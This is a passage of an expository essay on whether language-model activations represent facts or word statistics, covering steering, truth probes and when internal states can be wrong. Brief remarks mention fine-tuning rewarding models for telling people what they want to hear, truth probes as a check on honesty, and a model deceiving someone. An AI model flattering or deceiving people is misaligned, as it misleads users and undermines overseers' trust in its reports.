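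A more recent experiment tests whether steering can work without changing any words. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write short passages about two zones with arbitrary names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then ran the finished text through each model again, adding a positive or negative direction while the model processed the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone.

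A transformer stores intermediate results for each token and consults them when it processes later ones. The steering could therefore leave a trace in these stored results even though every visible word was the same. Berg and Kaiser measured the effect as

$$\Delta m = m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad m = \log p_S - \log p_U$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of choosing the steered zone and $p_U$ the probability of choosing the other. Positive steering made the steered zone more attractive and negative steering made it less so, in proportion to the strength of the steering. They found a robust effect in five of the seven models.

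This rules out the simplest version of lexical mediation, in which the model just reacts to pleasant words that steering made it write. The stored results might still link the zone's name to pleasant vocabulary. But that link has to be specific to one of two arbitrary names and affect a later choice between them, which no fixed association with "K7" could do.

If the state has content, *this zone is good* describes it better than *I felt good here*. When the passages described someone else's visit, the effect was about the same size, and it also changed the model's predictions about what a third person would choose. In one family of models, the effect was nearly absent before fine-tuning and appeared mainly when training began to compare preferred with rejected answers. This fits Shea's theory, on which the content could depend on what this later training rewarded.

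### Canberra or Sydney?

None of these experiments compares the two explanations directly. The experiment that Williams proposes would, because it uses countries such as Australia, where the real capital and the city that writers mention most often are probably different. It could go like this:

1. Choose a layer and measure how closely its activations for countries and cities match the real capitals, and how closely they match the word statistics.
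2. Adjust the activations to match the real capitals better, while keeping their match with the word statistics as steady as possible.
3. Start again from the original activations and do the reverse, with adjustments of the same size.
4. Compare how much each change improves the model's performance.

If the model relies on the real capitals, there should be a layer where strengthening the match with the real capitals improves performance more than strengthening the match with the word statistics, and where weakening it reduces performance more. Performance means how well the model does what its training rewarded, whether that was producing probable text or true answers.

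When Williams proposed this, the closest existing experiment was by Chen and colleagues, and it changed only the match with real geography. The work on valence doesn't supply the missing test, because an arbitrary zone isn't actually pleasant or unpleasant, so there is no fact for the text to conflict with. In 2026 Barenholtz was still calling for tests in which a property conflicts with the words that usually go with it.

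Chen and colleagues' results suggest that strengthening either match may help very little if a model already performs near its limit. Researchers would then have to rely on weakening a match, and they would need to show that the damage came from losing that match in particular and not from general disruption. They could do this by comparing it with the damage from random changes of the same size.

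A deeper difficulty is that the model could use more than one word statistic. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" overall, but most writers follow "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". Predicting text requires the second statistic, which agrees with the fact. So if the model did better with Canberra, that would be evidence against it relying on which names occur together, but it could still rely on which name follows "The capital of Australia is". To rule that out, researchers would need facts that writers usually get wrong even when they state them directly, or different kinds of writer who complete the same sentence differently.

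### Are facts and word statistics rivals?

A language model's state can carry information about both words and the world, although comparisons with static embeddings can make it seem that the state must be about one or the other. The information about the world may come from word statistics. A cell in a frog's eye can represent flies even though it responds to a pattern of light, because the pattern carries information about flies. Similarly, British spellings carry information about longitude, so a model that uses them may have states that aren't only about spelling. Barenholtz accepts that a state can carry both kinds of information and doesn't claim that language models lack internal models of the world.

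A state's correlation with the world and its correlation with word associations compete as explanations of what a model does with that state. For Shea, the important question is which correlation can explain the model's success without the other. Evidence from static embeddings can't settle this, however well the embeddings predict latitude, because the question is about how the model uses the state in later steps.

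Researchers could test whether a model relies on word associations by choosing places whose associations suggest the wrong location. Réunion is a French island in the Indian Ocean, and texts about it mention French politics, the euro and Paris, as well as Mauritius and volcanoes. If a model used the French associations to judge which of two places is further south, it would tend to put Réunion too far north, and strengthening those associations should increase the error. If it used an internal state that represents latitude, researchers should be able to change the French associations without changing the answer, and changing that state should move Réunion past other places in order of their latitudes.

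The results could also differ between tasks. A model might use Réunion's French associations to predict the language of a shop sign there, and the island's latitude to say when summer begins. There would then be no single answer to what the whole pattern of activations represents. Different parts of it could be vehicles with different contents, or one part could carry both kinds of information while later layers used only one kind for each task.

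## Can a network's internal state be wrong?

If Llama-2 outputs that Réunion is in the northern hemisphere, its answer is wrong, but there may be no wrong state inside the model. The model might have a state that puts Réunion in the wrong place, or it might have no state for the island's position and produce the answer from the French words associated with its name. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what would make a pattern of activations wrong.

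### Causes, correlations and errors

Millière and Buckner hold that the capacity for error distinguishes a representation from a mere effect or a reflex. A dent in a car door, for example, is an effect of a collision, but it can't be wrong about what hit the car. A theory that counts everything that causes a state as part of that state's content runs into the disjunction problem, because the state could then never be wrong.

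An imperfect correlation doesn't supply the missing error. Suppose we give a network 100 sentences with plural subjects and 100 with singular subjects, and a certain state occurs in 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. Then

$$P(\text{plural} \mid \text{state}) = \frac{90}{90 + 10} = 0.9$$

The 10 singular cases are errors only if the state means that the subject *is* plural, and the correlation alone doesn't establish that. The state could instead mean only that the subject is plural with a probability of 0.9. That meaning fits all 100 cases equally well, because the 10 singular cases are the reason the probability is 0.9 and not 1.

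*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an online forum, argues that most research on networks' internals doesn't address the problem of misrepresentation. Harding addresses it with her third condition, after information and use, which is that the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

She distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all. A layer that carries no information about parts of speech doesn't misrepresent any word as a verb. To misrepresent a word, the layer must generally carry this information, and later layers must process its activations for that input as if the word were a different part of speech.

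Harding imagines that BERT, after training to judge grammar, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that the model has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activations so that probes for part of speech move closer to the right answer, while probes for other properties stay roughly where they were. The distance from the right answer is

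$$D = \sum_z p(z) \log_2 \frac{p(z)}{g(z)}$$

where $p$ gives the true probability of each label and $g$ gives the probe's. When the right answer is certainly "noun", this reduces to $-\log_2 g(\text{noun})$. If the change raises the probe's probability for "noun" from 0.1 to 0.8, the distance falls from 3.3 to 0.3. If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, that is evidence that the state misrepresented the word and that this caused the bad judgement.

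Probabilities also allow for sentences that leave a question open. In another of Harding's invented examples, GPT-3 is given "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and its output is that the patient was unwell. When "he" replaces "she", its output is that the doctor was unwell. One explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male. The sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender, so "female" wouldn't be the right answer either. Correcting the state would presumably mean changing it so that the probe's probabilities for "male" and "female" move closer to equal.

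### Can error and failure come apart?

Yetman drops the condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Harding includes it because misrepresentation is supposed to explain why a system fails, but Yetman thinks misrepresentation and failure are too loosely connected. A map of Toronto that is right only about the highways works as well as an accurate map for a driver who uses only the highways. Someone can also fail with an accurate map, as in the case of the reversed compass. Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation that can't be false, since nobody can know something untrue.

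These examples show that a system can succeed with an incorrect representation and fail with a correct one. They don't show that a state can represent something without being able to misrepresent it. The highway map is wrong about the side streets even if no driver finds out. The belief involved in knowledge could have been false if things had been different, even though knowledge itself can't be false. Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle, so the examples don't refute her condition. Dropping every condition of this kind would also bring back the disjunction problem.

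Shea holds that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure, but he doesn't think that correct representation always leads to success or misrepresentation to failure. An animal can represent its surroundings correctly and still fail because its movements go wrong, or misrepresent them and succeed by luck. Natural selection can also favour a predator detector that gives frequent false alarms, in which case the animal will often misrepresent although the detector works as evolution shaped it to.

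The philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed a harder case, in which a creature always represents a predator 30 feet away as being 20 feet away. It runs faster as a result, which helps it survive. Shea replies that if the state controls only running, and that speed is the best one for a predator at 30 feet, then the state correctly represents a predator at 30 feet. The state could mean 20 feet only if something else gave it that content, such as a second behaviour in which the creature throws stones 20 feet.

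The same issue could arise in a language model. Suppose Llama-2's states appeared to put every city two degrees too far north. If the model used them only to determine which of two cities is further north, the shift would make no difference. By Shea's reasoning, we would have no grounds for calling the states wrong, because we might have misread their scale. Now suppose later layers also used the states to determine which hemisphere a city is in, with zero as the equator. The model would put Nairobi, which is about 1.3 degrees south, in the northern hemisphere. This second use would establish that zero on the scale means the equator, so the state for Nairobi would be wrong.

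### Correcting a wrong plural

Grammatical number makes a simpler test case, because experiments have already shown that BERT carries this information and uses it to choose verbs. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could find out whether a misrepresentation caused the mistake:

1. Apply a probe for the number of the subject, and check whether it reads "plural".
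2. If it does, shift the activations until the probe reads "singular", leaving other information intact.
3. Let the model continue, and check whether it now produces "is".

If the verb changes, they would count this as evidence, though not proof, that the state carried incorrect information about number and that this led to the wrong verb. They propose this test but don't report a result.

Both the probe and the correction are needed to tell whether a wrong state caused the mistake. If the probe reads "singular" and the model still writes "are", the state is probably right and the mistake comes from elsewhere, such as a shortcut that copies the number of the nearest noun. If the probe reads "plural" but correcting the state doesn't change the verb, the state may be wrong but not the cause of the mistake, or another part of the model may be enough to produce "are" by itself.

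A strong enough push towards "singular" might produce "is" regardless of what caused the original mistake, so this test needs the same comparison with random changes that other interventions need.

We have assumed that the state is about the number of the subject, "key". If it is instead about the number of the nearest noun, "cabinets", then "plural" is correct, and the mistake lies in how later layers use the state. Shifting the state to "singular" would correct the verb in either case. So even with a perfect result, we couldn't tell whether the state was wrong unless we already had a reason to say what it is supposed to be about.

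On Shea's theory, the state represents the subject's number if training shaped the model to produce verbs that agree with their subjects. The state's correlation with the subject's number explains that agreement directly, while its correlation with the nearest noun's number explains it only because the nearest noun is usually the subject. So in this sentence the state is wrong about the subject's number, much as the frog's cell is wrong about a pellet.

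We also need a standard for calling the model's verb wrong. People sometimes write "the key to the cabinets are", and pre-training rewards a model for predicting this error when it occurs, so training doesn't penalise every violation of agreement. We can still call the model's "are" a mistake because agreement is the rule that explains most of its success with verbs.

Millière and Buckner accept that their test can be applied only once they have a theory of what would make the state correct. They cite a related point by the philosopher David Chalmers, who sees the possibility of error more as a requirement that any theory of content must meet than as something that determines what a state represents.

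The standard for error could also come from future learning. Millière and Buckner mention Buckner's 2021 proposal that a state represents whatever the system's own error correction would make it indicate better over time. If further learning would tie the state more closely to the subject's number, then the state represents that number. This proposal suits a network during training, but it is less clear how it applies to a model whose weights no longer change, unless we count what further training would do.

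### Looking for a state that marks truth

States that supposedly encode whether a statement is true are the hardest to assess. The subject of a sentence appears in the text, but the words "Paris is in France" don't show whether the sentence is true. If a model had a state that marked statements as true or false, researchers could use it to check whether the model's answers were honest.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) begins its case for looking inside a language model with the difficulty of finding out what the model believes in other ways. We can learn which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by offering them a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. A language model can't collect the money, and we don't know that it would want it. Its answers are also unreliable evidence of what it believes, since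 fine-tuning rewards it for telling people what they want to hear.

Researchers train truth probes as they train other probes. They label statements as true or false, then train the probe on the network's activations, usually those at the last token. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes this way that were highly accurate on their own data.

However, their data contained sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. This happened even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

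Millière and Buckner suggest that such a probe may have learned to detect something like whether a sentence is simple, affirmative and could appear on Wikipedia. This would explain why some probes did worse than chance. "Paris is not the capital of France" contains words that often occur together in true sentences, so a probe that detected only these associations would classify it as true, and would make the same kind of error on every negated statement.

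Another method, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, doesn't use labels. It relies mainly on consistency between a statement $S$ and its negation:

$$P(S) + P(\text{not } S) = 1$$

Researchers can use this method without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a state that tracks truth shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. But many properties other than truth also satisfy the equation. For example, exactly one of $S$ and "not $S$" is true in any fully specified imaginary world, so a probe for what is true in that world would pass. The method was also fragile when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negations.

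These early experiments show that two methods failed, but the models may still have had a state for truth. More recent work has found similar problems in measuring a model's confidence. Millière and Buckner report a 2025 argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that none of the three main methods is reliable. Asking a model how sure it is gives answers that vary by chance. Repeating a question and counting how often the answer stays the same gives a result that depends on settings the user controls. The third method uses next-token probabilities, but the probability of a token isn't the same as confidence in a claim.

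### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a state that could usefully play the role of belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The state should mark statements correctly where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logic, work for combinations of statements, and give the same result when we rephrase a statement.
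- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it should work across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it in producing its output.

They require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. But accuracy alone can't show that a state represents truth. Researchers can train and test a probe only on statements whose truth is settled, and among those, the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online, or that most Westerners believe. A state that represented one of these other properties would also score high on accuracy.

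This makes errors both important and hard to interpret. If a probe marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, the state might track truth and be wrong in this case, or it might correctly track what people commonly believe. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend using statements the model should get right to establish what a state tracks before using that state to look for false beliefs. They consider Harding's misrepresentation condition redundant for their purposes, since any state that represents truth can assign the wrong truth value to a statement. But this argument applies only once we know that the state represents truth.

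We can apply the standards to experiments that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. They looked for directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones. They then changed the activations along those directions and asked the model whether the statements were true.

| Standard | How the truth directions did |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Well on simple, uncontroversial facts |
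| Coherence | Doubtful, since positive and negated statements about cities seemed to have different truth directions |
| Uniformity | Doubtful, since even such closely related statements may need separate formulas |
| Use | Some support, since the changes could make a model treat false statements as true and vice versa |

This is better evidence than a successful probe alone, but it doesn't show that the models had a single state for truth. The lack of uniformity may partly result from how researchers look for that state. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for logically complex statements worked better in later layers, perhaps because a model has to assess "A" and "B" before "A and B". Herrmann and Levinstein would still count a representation as uniform if researchers had a general method for predicting where to find it.

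The evidence of use is also limited to a task in which the model labels statements, while beliefs affect what people do in many other situations. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a possible test in which a model must choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers pushed its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and it then chose the newspaper, it would be using the state for more than answering questions about truth. Such tests are harder to design than tests for grammar because the right effect depends on the model's aims. A model trying to deceive someone would also do better with true beliefs, but it would give different answers.

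### Would such a state be a belief?

A state could have content without meeting these standards. Yetman points out that accuracy, coherence and uniformity may be reasonable requirements for belief but not for representation in general. For example, two lines can look different in length to someone who knows they are equal. The visual state conflicts with the person's belief but still represents the lines.

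A state could also meet Shea's conditions without being a belief, since his theory covers only subpersonal states. On this theory, a truth direction might have content if information about truth helped explain how a model did what training shaped it to do. A state that marked a false statement as true would then misrepresent that statement, whether or not the model believed it.

One reason to hesitate before treating a truth direction as a belief is that beliefs are made of concepts, which people can recombine. Someone who can think that Paris is in France and that Ottawa is in Canada can also think that Paris is in Canada. A state's position along a truth direction has no concepts to recombine. The words in the prompt specify what the statement says, and the state only marks it as true or false. A truth direction could at most be one part of a belief, and researchers would have to look elsewhere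 in the model for the rest.

Some philosophers think we can attribute beliefs to a system without looking inside it. Millière and Buckner discuss a 2025 argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that we can reliably recognise when a chatbot answers a question, and that answering a question involves having beliefs and intentions. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, we wouldn't know which internal state, if any, was wrong when a chatbot gave a false answer.

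In 2025, Chalmers proposed a middle course he calls *propositional interpretability*. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing, hoping or fearing that it will rain. According to Millière and Buckner, Chalmers wants researchers to look for "generalized propositional attitudes", which needn't have all the features of human beliefs and desires. Researchers could then use these attitudes to explain what models do without first settling whether models have minds like ours.

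The four standards could help identify one of these attitudes, but Chalmers's programme requires more than a truth probe provides. A probe assesses a statement the researcher has chosen. To read a model's attitudes from its activations, researchers would have to find out which proposition a state is about and which attitude the model has towards it. The attitude affects whether the state can be wrong. Suppose a model is writing a novel set in an alternative Europe, and one of its states has the content that Lyon is the capital of France. The state is wrong if it functions as a belief about the real world, but it may be correct if it only keeps track of what is true in the novel.
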